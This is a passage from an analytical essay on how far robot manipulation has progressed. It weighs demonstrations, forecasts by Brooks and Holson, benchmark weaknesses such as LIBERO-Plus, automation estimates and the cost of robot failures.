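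Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of deep learning, objected that the announcement would mislead most readers into thinking a neural network had learned to solve the cube, when a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, had done the part that people find intellectually hard. OpenAI had named the algorithm in its announcement, but Marcus had a point about the title, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, which invites the mistake Mitchell describes of reading too much into a name. The result is still valuable as manipulation, because turning the faces of a cube with one hand is hard for people too, and no robot had learned to do it before.

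OpenAI presented the hand as a step toward general-purpose robots but set no deadline that could be checked. In 2021, its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba disclosed that he had disbanded the robotics team, explaining that progress was much faster in fields with plenty of data, which robotics lacked. OpenAI concentrated on language models, which turned out to be a quicker route to general ability, but it was working on robots again by 2026.

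Randomised simulation outlasted the team and helped make it normal to train walking robots in simulators. It spread less in work on robot hands, and Physical Intelligence relies heavily on human demonstrations, which Holson says can mean teleoperating the robot hundreds of times for one task. The cube therefore gives claim A modest support within robotics and very little outside it. It gives claim B almost no support, because no job consists of turning one familiar object in one hand, and the robot dropped the cube in most attempts, which is too often for a job.

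A reader in 2019 could have predicted most of this. Training the hand to handle one object had taken thousands of simulated years, which suggested that a second object might also need a lot of training.

### How good is Brooks's record?

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Some of the predictions give the latest year by which he expected something to happen, while many others give the earliest year it could happen. After eight years, he judged that they had held up pretty well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic.

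Brooks's 2018 predictions have held up well, though they went against the optimism of the time, when executives were promising driverless cars within a few years. He predicted that before 2028 no robot would carry a package from a van into a house, or help elderly people with several physical tasks such as washing and getting out of bed. Robots don't look close to doing either, and in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) he declared both predictions correct eighteen months early. He settled five others in the same post, which left 19 open. Not all five went in his favour. He had expected suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, and he admits that this was too optimistic.

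Brooks's most important miss is about Waymo. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He concedes that Waymo offered something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years before that date. But he puts the prediction in a category he calls "hemming and hawing" rather than scoring it as a plain miss, because remote workers help the cars and the cars are more selective than human drivers about where they stop.

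Brooks's objection about remote workers is fair, since the executives of 2017 had promised cars that needed no help. In mid-2026, however, he relaxed the rule for another prediction, that fifty big cities would not have such services before 2028. He now counts services with remote workers and still expects to be right. If the same standard applies to his 2032 prediction, he can defend it only with his objection about stopping places.

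One of his hits is also debatable. Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models, which became famous in 2023, as fulfilling that prediction. The timing was right, but language models are deep learning, as his own description of them makes clear, so this looks more like half a hit. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models, and that he was too optimistic about conversational agents with long-term memory, which he had expected to see in use by 2025.

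The wording of the predictions also matters. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" fails only if the event happens sooner, and it remains correct if the event never happens. Anyone who makes many such predictions about slow-moving technologies will have a good record. Brooks's scorecard is strong evidence that the executives expected progress too soon, but much weaker evidence about how long anything will take. The same limit applies to his newer prediction that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, which rests partly on his view that developers neglect touch and force. The Waymo case shows that his predicted dates can be years too late.

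### Is manipulation where driving was in 2015?

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins think robot manipulation in 2026 feels like self-driving did in 2015. Understanding AI, which quotes them, describes the same pattern of impressive demonstrations followed by a long struggle with unusual situations. This fits Brooks's rule of thumb, which is that he has rarely seen a technology get into working robots less than ten years after its first laboratory demonstration.

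Driving took five years from 2015 to reach its first public driverless service, nine to reach a service open to anyone in San Francisco, and eleven to reach Waymo's present position. If manipulation followed the same path from 2026, a first narrow service would appear in about 2031, a broad one in a single city in about 2035, and something like today's Waymo in 2037. These dates only illustrate what the comparison would imply if taken literally, since Tellex and Watkins offered a feeling rather than a timetable.

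Manipulation can be expected to take longer than driving, because driving is one task with three main controls (steering, power and brakes), while manipulation is thousands of tasks with different objects. The field may also lack the right method. According to Tellex and Watkins (2026) in *Why Robotics Is a Pre-Paradigm Field*, most leading companies are betting on training a VLA on web data, fine-tuning it on teleoperated examples, and then improving it with reinforcement learning. They think this approach may finally unify robotics, but they also think it may resemble the work of Joseph Priestley, who isolated oxygen in 1774 but misunderstood it because he relied on a false theory of combustion.

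Manipulation has other advantages over driving. A clumsy robot arm is less likely to kill someone than a car is. A company can start with one task behind a safety fence, whereas a driverless taxi must handle everything on the street from its first day. Some recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress in manipulation. In September 2025 Holson published fifteen household challenges and expected the hardest to take a year to a year and a half. Physical Intelligence completed most of them within about three months, though only after training on each task. Holson had thought that home robots were at least 15 years away, and he now says at least six.

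The comparison is therefore useful mainly as a warning against treating a good demonstration as a nearly finished product. It cannot supply a date.

### Why three cases do not give a base rate

It would be convenient to say that milestones of this kind lead to the predicted consequences in some known share of cases, and to start from that share when the next one comes along. Three cases are far too few. Suppose a share $p$ of such forecasts come true on time. The chance that three independent forecasts all fail is

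$$(1-p)^3$$

Three failed forecasts in a row are compatible with anything from a hopeless forecasting record to a fairly good one. If half of all forecasts come true, three in a row will still fail one time in eight. Even if 63% come true, three in a row will fail about one time in twenty.

The calculation is also too generous, because nobody chose these cases at random. Writers keep citing Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Urmson's about his son because missed forecasts are more memorable than ones that came true on schedule. The cases are not independent either, since all three used neural networks in the same decade. The number of misses also depends on the question being asked. The cube result came with no dated forecast, self-driving cars arrived later than forecast, and image recognition prompted a wrong forecast about jobs but did indicate wider progress in AI.

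A proper base rate would need a list of milestones and the forecasts attached to them, drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. The closest to this is the set of eighteen forecasts by executives that Brooks tracks, all of which were wrong. But they are all about self-driving cars and failed for much the same reason, so they are closer to one observation than to eighteen independent ones.

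## How can a new benchmark or a changed definition of success be told apart from real progress?

It was clear that the executives who promised driverless cars by 2021 were wrong, because they had named an outcome and a date. Targets in robotics are often vaguer. A developer may announce one task and complete an easier version of it, and once a robot has done a task, a sceptic may decide that it never mattered. Benjie Holson's household challenges make both errors easier to catch, because he wrote down what a robot had to do, why he thought it was hard and roughly when he expected a robot to do it.

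### The September list

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson wrote in September 2025 that the first robot games in Beijing had disappointed him because people want robots to do chores. He set 15 tasks, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five events (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet work), and promised to mail real medals to the winners.

Most of the impressive robots of the time learned by imitating hundreds of teleoperated recordings of an activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds. Holson thought this approach had four weaknesses. Operators could not feel the forces at the robot's wrists, they could do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them, the hands had no useful sense of touch, and movements were accurate only to about one to three centimetres. These weaknesses matter little for folding a T-shirt, which is why so many companies had videos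 of it. Holson therefore chose tasks where they should matter. Using a spray bottle requires one strong finger that moves independently, and a key has to be turned around in the hand and lined up precisely. He predicted that roboticists would need new techniques to complete the list.

To win, a team had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously and taking no more than ten times as long as Holson had. These rules disqualified Holson's own earlier robot, which had once got through a self-closing pull door but took more than four minutes and needed a special doorstop.

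IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October, with a robot that went through a round-knob door in 18 seconds. On 22 December, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) showed robots doing ten of the tasks: going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, folding an inside-out T-shirt, using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich, cleaning a window, using a dog poop bag, washing a greasy pan, cleaning peanut butter off their own grippers and wiping a counter. The company had fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, the successor to π0.5, separately for these tasks, with less than nine hours of data for most of them.

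Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 tasks, one more than the company itself counts. The extra task is probably peeling an orange, which the robot did with a metal tool. Holson had ruled out tools, and Physical Intelligence does not count the orange as a success. Another company, Sunday Robotics, had a robot roll up matched socks. Together with IHMC's door task, that brought the total to 12 of 15 tasks in less than four months.

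Holson accepted the result. A robotics newsletter, *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, quotes the person who selected the tasks, evidently Holson, as saying he had thought that spreading peanut butter needed force feedback and that keys and socks needed hands with many fingers. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, because Physical Intelligence had managed with cameras and pincer grippers. Cameras on the robot's wrists partly made up for the missing sense of touch, because they show the bread squashing under the knife and the model can estimate the force from that.

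One part of Holson's forecast held up. He had estimated that the hardest laundry task, hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, was three to ten years away, partly because a strong, dexterous hand small enough to fit in a sleeve would be hard to build. Physical Intelligence did not attempt the task, because its gripper is too wide for the sleeve.

### What the ten tasks showed

The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, which is far too low for a product, though the company says it did not do everything it could to raise the figure. We also don't know how the robots would have done elsewhere. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting and a different sock might be enough to make the policy fail, and that each step toward generality seems to take about ten times as much data. At that rate, eight hours of sock data would become 80 hours for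 a policy that handles one more kind of variation and 800 hours, or 100 working days, for two. These numbers are rough, but they show how much work can remain after a successful video.

Physical Intelligence's comparison with a baseline is more informative about generality than the medals are. The company also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but not from robots, and this baseline failed at every task. The broad robot training that came before fine-tuning must therefore have contributed a lot, and that training was not designed around Holson's list. This is decent evidence that teaching a robot a new manual skill now takes less effort. It is weaker evidence about which part of the robot training helped, because the baseline had none.

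It also matters that an outsider chose the tasks. Soon afterwards, Figure, a humanoid robot company, released a video of a robot working autonomously for four minutes and performing 61 actions in a row. That may be just as impressive, but Figure was free to pick a task that suited its robot. Physical Intelligence had less freedom, although it could still leave tasks out. If its 52% is an average over the 11 tasks it showed, counting the dress shirt as a twelfth task at 0% would lower it to about 48%.

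Small changes in a task's wording can matter more than that. Physical Intelligence disclosed each of its departures from Holson's version:

| Holson's version | Physical Intelligence's version | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Someone drops a keyring into the robot's hand, and the robot may not put it down | The robot picks the key up from a table | Recovering from an awkward starting grip |
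| Peel an orange without tools | The robot uses a metal tool | Strong and precise fingertips |
| A robot that can move around, though Holson was undecided about requiring this | A fixed robot for some tasks | Probably little, since these tasks happen in one place |

"A robot can use a key" and "a robot can peel an orange" would be fair headlines for either column, but only the left-hand column covers the hand skills Holson wanted to test.

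### Did the January list move the goalposts?

In January 2026 Holson published 15 harder tasks. He explains in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that teams had completed nearly all the earlier challenges about 15 months sooner than he expected. The new tasks include catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away, hammering a nail flush with the wood, putting a duvet into its cover, sorting a poker hand while hiding it from an opponent, and helping a person carry a coffee table through a door.

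Moving the goalposts means denying that a success counts because one dislikes the result. Replacing a test is different if the old result still counts and the new test either fixes a fault in the old one or is openly meant to measure something else. Holson did a bit of each.

The ketchup task corrects a flaw in an earlier task. In September, Holson had asked for a robot to wet a sponge and wipe a counter, which describes a motion. Several commenters had complained that robots in the cleaning tasks only waved a sponge around, so he now asked for a counter with no ketchup residue on it, which tests whether the robot cleaned it. A robot that could really clean would do as well on the new task as on the old one.

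Most of the other new tasks on the January list test abilities that the September tasks rarely or never required. No September task required fast reactions, and few required much strength or cooperation with a person. A robot that can't throw a yo-yo may still wash pans very well, so failure on the January list does not invalidate success on the September one.

The key task comes closest to a moved goalpost. Holson listed a harder version as still unclaimed, in which someone drops the key into one gripper and the robot inserts it without using the other. He had mentioned the drop in September but had not banned the second gripper. But he had written that the task was meant to require difficult manipulation within the hand, which a robot avoids by passing the key back and forth between two grippers. He also did not withdraw any credit for the easier version.

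Holson no longer requires videos at normal speed, because he found it impossible to make robot companies post them. This makes the January list a slightly worse test, since viewers may find it harder to check that a robot took no more than ten times as long as he did. For the duvet cover, that limit is 46 minutes.

The accusation that Holson moved the goalposts is mostly unfair, because he publicly admitted he had been wrong and shortened his forecast for home robots. It would be fair if he had promised that the September tasks would convince him, then asked for the January tasks without changing any of his estimates.

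No team seems to have completed a task from the January list by early December 2026. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) gives a partial indication of how hard some of the tasks are, reporting that humanoids at the August games struggled to hammer nails. Robots at the same games made beds, but Holson's bed-making task specifies two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows.

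The absence of winners is only weak evidence that robots can't do the tasks. When Holson wrote in January, nobody had claimed the silver medal for a self-closing push door, although Physical Intelligence had already won gold with a pull door, which he considers harder. Presumably nobody had bothered, since a company that has already done well on such a list gains little from more medals.

Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that a robot from Star Motion Era, a Chinese robotics company, peeled an orange without a tool in 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence's robot, which used one. Star Motion Era also reportedly beat Physical Intelligence's time for using a key, 49 seconds to 66, and taught its robot the sock task with 120 examples rather than 176. If this is right, the orange task on the September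 list is no longer open. But Holson does not appear to have confirmed it, and the reports overstate the result. gmt8press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) describes a global competition, but teams send videos to a blogger at any time. "First place in three tasks" means that the company beat one earlier entry on three of the 15 tasks.

### How a score can rise while the ability stays the same

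Holson's original rules blocked some of the usual ways to make a robot look better than it is. The ban on cutting the video matters most for long tasks. Suppose making a sandwich takes ten steps and the robot succeeds at each step 80% of the time. It will complete all ten steps without a mistake in about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰), so an uncut video would take about nine tries on average. If the company can cut the video, it can film each step until it works, which takes an average of 1.25 tries per step, and the finished video looks the same.

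Even an uncut video proves only that the robot succeeded once. A policy that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The medals therefore could not have distinguished Physical Intelligence's robot, which succeeded 52% of the time on average, from a much worse one. We know its success rate only because the company published it.

Sped-up video hides how slow a robot is, which matters for the cost of the work. If a person needs four seconds for a task and a robot needs 40, playing the robot's video at ten times normal speed makes them look equally fast.

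Teleoperation can distort comparisons between years even when nobody hides it. At the 2025 games in Beijing, according to All About Industries, the robot with the fastest 100-metre time was remotely controlled. The organisers adjusted for this and gave the gold medal to Tiangong Ultra, which was slower but ran autonomously. Anyone measuring improvement from year to year therefore has to compare autonomous runs with other autonomous runs.

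Partial credit has a similar effect. Physical Intelligence reported average task progress of 72% alongside its success rate of 52%. If each success counts as full progress, the failed attempts must have averaged about 42%, because

$$0.52\times 1 + 0.48\times 0.42 \approx 0.72$$

A progress score is useful to researchers because it separates a robot that fails at the last step from one that never picks up the knife. The baseline made 9% progress without a single success. But nobody would pay for a sandwich that is only 42% made, and a progress score can rise for years before the success rate does. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in 50 everyday tasks from making toast to tidying a room (Stanford HAI, *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics*, 2025), also gives partial credit. The winning team in 2025 scored about 26%, so its simulated robot fully completed at most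 about 26% of its attempts, and probably far fewer.

Simulated benchmarks can also hide how slowly a model makes decisions. A typical one pauses while the model chooses each movement, even if that takes two seconds. The pause doesn't matter when a robot picks up a block that is lying still, but it does with Holson's thrown egg, which is in the air for perhaps half a second. A model that takes a fifth of a second per decision would get two decisions before the egg arrived, whereas in a paused simulator it could take any amount of time over each one. Scores from such simulators are fair evidence of whether a model can choose the right movement, but researchers have to measure separately whether it can do so in time.

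### What happens when someone moves the camera

The most common weakness is testing a robot in nearly the same scene where it trained. Researchers have used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, to measure how much this can matter. Liu, Zhu and colleagues released it in 2023 to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Most developers of VLAs instead fine-tune a model on four sets of ten tasks, with about 50 demonstrations per task, and then test it on the same tasks with the objects in slightly different starting positions. By 2025, several models scored above 95%.

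In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei and colleagues kept the tasks the same but varied seven conditions: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. Modest changes to the viewpoint or starting position cut the success rate from 95% to below 30%. Changing the wording made little difference, and further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions altogether. The scene was usually enough to identify the task.

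In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou and colleagues found that models that scored above 90% on the standard test fell to 0% after larger changes to the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. Some models kept making the same grasping motion even after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object. When every test scene looks like the training scenes, a model can do well by repeating a memorized path, so a high score on the standard test doesn't show whether the model has learned how to pick up a bowl or only memorized the movement.

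Results on the changed scenes matter if the 95% is cited as evidence of general ability, or if the robot will work in a home, where lighting and layout change every day. Some changes matter less in a factory, where the camera can be bolted down. One could also call moving the camera an unfair test for a model that has only seen the table from one position, since it has had no chance to learn how the view changes. But suppose that 10% of the situations in a home resemble training, where the robot succeeds 95% of the time, and the rest resemble the changed scenes, where it succeeds 30% of the time. The robot would then succeed in 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 30%, or about 37%, of attempts. Raising the standard score from 95% to 99% would add less than half a percentage point.

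These studies tested 2025 models in simulation, and newer models may do much better. By then, Physical Intelligence's robots had cleaned kitchens in homes that were not in their training data, which a policy that had only memorized paths could not do. The results are better evidence about the benchmark than about the limits of VLAs. They will also become outdated, because developers can train on moved cameras and changed lighting once they know a test includes them. A high score on LIBERO-Plus would then need the same scrutiny as a high score on LIBERO.

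### When sceptics redefine success

People who work on AI have long complained about the opposite error, which is to dismiss real progress. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), the writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever someone got a computer to do something that seemed intelligent, critics replied that it wasn't really thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summarized this habit, now known as the AI effect, as the rule that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Someone who applies this rule will never recognize any progress in AI.

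But some redefinitions are correct. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When computers reached the level of the world champion in the 1990s, he said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He was right to change his mind, even though this looks like a clear example of the AI effect. The programs had won by sheer search, so winning at chess did not require general intelligence as he had assumed.

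Hofstadter could point to something about how the programs worked, which is a good start, but an explanation is easy to produce after the event. It becomes more credible if it also predicts what machines will fail at next. Holson tested his explanation of laundry folding this way. He had described folding as unusually well suited to existing methods, and he could easily have been accused of the AI effect, since a few years earlier nobody had known how to make a robot fold clothes. He then used the same explanation to pick tasks that those methods should fail at, but they succeeded at most of them. His reasons for discounting the laundry videos were therefore weaker than they had looked, and anyone who relied on them should now give those videos somewhat more weight.

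Probability theory sets a limit on how selectively anyone can react to a test. If $H$ is some claim about robots and $E$ is success on the test, then

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H\mid E) + P(\text{not }E)\,P(H\mid \text{not }E)$$

Confidence in a claim before a test must equal the average of the confidence one would have after success and after failure, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that useful home robots will arrive within ten years, and a 40% chance that a robot will pass some test. If passing would raise the 20% to 35%, then failing must lower it to 10%, because 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%. A sceptic whose confidence would not change after a success must therefore also leave it unchanged after a failure. Likewise, an enthusiast who dismisses every failure as a temporary engineering problem cannot count the successes as evidence.

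### Three questions for a new target

The first test of a new target is whether somebody stated it before the attempt, in enough detail for others to check the result. Holson's tasks easily pass this test. Star Motion Era's orange video also passes if it meets his rules, because the company did not invent the task. A new record does not pass if the company announcing it has just defined the category.

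Whether a new benchmark measures progress also depends on the claim being tested. Physical Intelligence wanted to show that its model could learn many different skills from little data, and ten tasks from an outsider's list are a fairly good test of that, but a poor test of whether robots can take over housework. Turning a sock inside out is a small part of doing laundry, and according to an article on interest.co.nz, no robot can yet reliably do the whole process, which includes carrying the basket, sorting clothes for different programmes, and hanging, folding and ironing them.

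The last test is whether anyone would have reported a failure, and even Holson's lists do badly on it. If Physical Intelligence had spent December trying and failing to make a sandwich, it would have had no reason to publish the result, and the medal would have stayed unclaimed. LIBERO-Plus does better because the researchers tested other people's models and reported the low scores.

Holson's ketchup task could pass all three with a small change. A company would announce the date beforehand, someone else would choose 20 kitchens that the robot had never seen, and the company would publish all 20 results. If the robot cleaned all 20 counters, that would only show with 95% confidence that it is at least 86% reliable. But a prospective buyer would learn far more from that than from a medal, and a sceptic who had agreed to the terms would find the result hard to dismiss.

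## What work do robots do now, and what would let them do more?

Claim B, that machines will soon take over particular manual work, depends on whether many buyers decide that a robot can do a given job at a price worth paying. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) is the best-known attempt to predict which jobs across a whole economy could be automated. It estimated that about 47% of American employment was at risk of computerisation and named three barriers: perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence.

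### From 70 jobs to 47%

Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine learning researchers, labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then described 702 occupations with nine scores from an American government database of job requirements. Osborne's slides give finger dexterity, originality and persuasion as examples, one for each barrier to automation. A Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method, estimated each occupation's probability of being automatable from the labels of occupations with similar scores. They classed occupations above 70% as high-risk, and these employed 47% of American workers.

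The 47% is therefore extrapolated from a few researchers' judgments about 70 jobs. It concerns what machines might be able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not predict how many jobs would disappear, which would also depend on wages and the price of the machines.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in a 2016 OECD paper that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations. A job consists of many tasks, which may differ considerably between people with the same job title. From workers' survey answers about the tasks they did, the three estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

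The objection is sound, but the lower figure does not limit how many jobs could be lost. Suppose ten people work in a hotel laundry and each spends 40% of the day folding towels. If a robot takes over the folding, six people can do the rest. Unless the laundry takes in more washing, it needs four fewer workers, even though no occupation has disappeared.

In a reappraisal about ten years after their first paper, Frey and Osborne wrote that language models had weakened two of their barriers to automation, creativity and the social intelligence people use online. They thought in-person work was safer. One of their early predictions, in Long Finance's *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, has held up. They expected automated workers in warehouses, hospitals and airports long before homes, because homes are less structured.

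### Fourteen tasks

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), published in February 2026 by the research institute Epoch AI, reviewed what robots could do on their own. It excluded robots that follow a fixed script or a remote operator, and therefore most industrial robots in use. It assigned each of 14 tasks to one of five stages, based on the best robot for that task, humanoid or not.

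| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
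| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items; manoeuvring underwater |

Eleven of these tasks mainly involve handling objects, and only one of them had moved beyond the laboratory, compared with all three navigation tasks. Rivière and Denain attribute the difference to the precision required, since a robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

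A task's stage depends a great deal on how broadly one defines the task. The Chinese battery maker CATL has humanoids on its production lines that plug connectors on floppy cables into battery packs, and it claims 99% reliability at human speed. Rivière and Denain still put cable work at "significant limits in the lab", because they defined it as wiring up a whole PC inside a cramped case. That definition is reasonable for measuring how capable robots are, but it can mislead when assessing claim B, because a factory that needs a robot to plug in the same connector all day doesn't need it to wire a PC.

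### Why picking came before cooking

Only one handling task has reached production, and Amazon's Vulcan is the main example. Vulcan is a robotic arm that takes products out of storage pods and stows others in compartments. It handles books, bottles and bags of Skittles at close to human speed, and calls for a person in the rare cases it can't manage. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse systems of this kind succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. But Vulcan barely moves from its spot and works in an area that people do not enter. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers, is similarly limited because an employee has to bring it to the right container.

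DYNA Robotics found paid work for a robot that folds laundry. In a 24-hour test, its model DYNA-1 folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Rivière and Denain put its speed at roughly 60% of a person's, which seems inconsistent with the napkin count. The robot folded about one napkin every 100 seconds, so a person would have to take about a minute, and few people need that long. The commercial record is more persuasive. In three months at a company called Monster Laundry, DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten business clients, and 99% were good enough. The other 1% is about 2,000 towels, but a person can refold a towel in a few seconds.

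Mistakes in a kitchen, such as overcooking a steak, are harder to undo, and the worst are dangerous. Chefs, including one with two Michelin stars, use robotic arms called Zippy to cook meat at about 60% of human speed, but people peel and cut the ingredients first. Other robots have made an omelette or a peanut butter sandwich. By early 2026, no robot apart from specialised kitchen machines had made pasta or a salad. None had learned a new recipe from a handful of demonstrations, as Rivière and Denain's definition of cooking requires.

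Furniture assembly was about as far off. In the closest attempt, a robot at Berkeley held the planks of a simple shelf in place while a person put in all the screws. The robot could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles for it to grip.

Rivière and Denain conclude that transfer is the bottleneck between demonstrations and deployment. Most of the robots they reviewed had further training on one task in one setting, and they advise readers not to assume that a skill carries over to other tasks or settings unless someone has shown that it does. Developers broadly agree. Black and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the biggest challenge in robotics was generalisation rather than agility or dexterity.

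But the robots already in commercial use needed only some kinds of transfer. Vulcan must handle unfamiliar products, but its building stays the same from day to day, and Amazon can arrange the shelves to suit it. DYNA's robot handles little except towels. A customer who controls the workplace can remove much of the need for transfer, but a builder or a family cannot.

This also raises doubt about whether better robots would change manufacturing much. Factories have spent decades splitting production into steps that a simple machine can repeat and steps that need human judgment, so there may be few jobs left that could be automated just by making robots more dexterous. Rivière and Denain mention this view and a reply to it, that robots that adapt easily could reach small firms that can't afford a custom assembly line. The reply seems right for a workshop that makes forty different products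 in small batches, where setting up a conventional robot for each product would cost more than the labour it saves.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, the humanoid robot company Figure tested transfer on a larger scale. Its chief executive announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work in them "without any new training" (Adcock, 2026). The robots, controlled by a model called Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported that they succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56% (*Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*, 2026).

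Adcock's phrase needs some explanation, because Figure had trained the robots on all three chores in other places. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new. Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技) reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that the scoring was strict. A robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, partial success earned nothing, and the attempt failed if a person intervened even once for safety.

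Helix 2.5 owes much of its success to pretraining on recordings of people. An otherwise identical model trained on the same task data without that pretraining succeeded in 9% of attempts according to the Chinese accounts, or 8% according to Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. Figure collects the recordings through an app, and Fox reports that the collection grows by about 35 minutes every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording continuously. In *Introducing Index*, which describes the collection, Figure calls generalisation "a data problem" and says it first tried to buy such data but found the vendors' data lacking in quantity, variety and quality.

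The gap between 9% and 56% is good evidence that recordings of people can teach a robot something useful in unfamiliar rooms. But it overstates Figure's improvement over its earlier method, because the 9% model started from random settings, while the previous Helix started from a model that had already learned from images and text. The comparison with the previous Helix is more modest and probably more relevant to a buyer. Helix 2.5 matched the older model's success rate with half as much task-specific data, and did so in 30 unfamiliar homes rather than in the one place where the older model had trained.

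极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry say Figure's model doesn't generalise at all. That seems too strong if Figure's numbers are right, since a policy that had only memorised its training rooms should fail almost everywhere else. But Figure chose the three chores and ran the test itself, and a fourth chore that the model hadn't been trained for would have been a harder test. Success at those three chores doesn't overturn the finding in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots fail about 88% of household tasks, reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026).

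A household would want much higher reliability than 56%. Rivière and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would open up a large consumer market, even at a price of around $20,000.

### Many steps, few complete successes

The gap between 56% and 90% is easier to understand step by step, because the chances of success at independent steps multiply, as in the ten-step sandwich example. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete ten steps about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete a hundred steps only about 37% of the time. To complete a hundred steps on 95% of attempts, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.95% of the time.

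As an illustration, if Figure's robots tidied living rooms at their overall success rate of 56% and a typical room had 14 toys, they would have dealt with each toy successfully about 96% of the time, because 0.96¹⁴ is about 0.56. The model without pretraining, with its 9% success rate, would have succeeded with about 84% of toys. Cutting failures per toy from 16% to 4% would therefore raise the success rate for a whole room sixfold. To tidy 90% of rooms, the robot would have to fail with fewer than one toy in a hundred.

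Robots can complete more multi-step tasks if they retry failed steps. If a robot with a 95% success rate per step detects each failure and gets one more try, with the same chance of success, its rate per step rises to 99.75%, and its chance of completing ten steps rises from 60% to about 98%. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a Figure video in which the robot missed its first grasp at the last item and went back for it from another angle.

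A robot can try again only if it can tell that it failed and the first attempt did no lasting damage. Towels and toys on a carpet meet both conditions, but a glass dropped on the floor does not. Even when the robot can retry, it may well fail again for the same reason, such as poor lighting or a hidden toy.

### What a failure costs

Whether 95% is good enough depends on money as well. Suppose a person earning $30 an hour does some task in one minute, which costs $0.50. A robot takes four minutes but costs only $5 an hour, or about $0.33 for the task. Each time it fails, an employee spends five minutes sorting things out, which costs $2.50. If $p$ is the robot's success rate, its average cost per task is

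$$\$0.33 + (1-p)\times \$2.50$$

At 95% success, using the robot costs about $0.46, slightly less than using the person, even though the robot is four times slower. At 90%, it costs about $0.58, and the person is cheaper. The two cost the same at about 93% success.

A cheaper or faster robot would help less than one might expect. Even if the robot cost nothing at all, it would need to succeed 80% of the time to match the person, because the repairs alone would otherwise cost more than $0.50. The cost of each failure matters much more:

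| What a failure leads to | Cost per failure | Success rate at which robot and person cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| A person does the task again | $0.50 | 67% |
| An employee spends five minutes putting it right | $2.50 | 93% |
| The robot breaks something worth $50 | $50 | 99.7% |

These numbers are invented, but they fit the pattern in paid work. A towel belongs in the first row, or above it. Warehouse picking can easily belong in the third, since an order may contain something fragile or expensive. Warehouse robots have reached the reliability that such goods require. Helix 2.5's 56% would be too low for any row.

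The calculation also assumes that nobody has to watch the robot. An employee paid $30 an hour to watch a single robot would add $2 to the cost of every four-minute task, many times what the robot saves. At 95% success the robot saves about four cents per task, so one person would have to look after at least 48 robots for the savings to cover the wage. At 99% success, 15 would be enough. Loki Robotics, whose robots clean offices and campuses in eight-hour shifts, told Rivière and Denain that many unusual situations had required teleoperation, and a buyer would need the number to estimate the cost of supervision.

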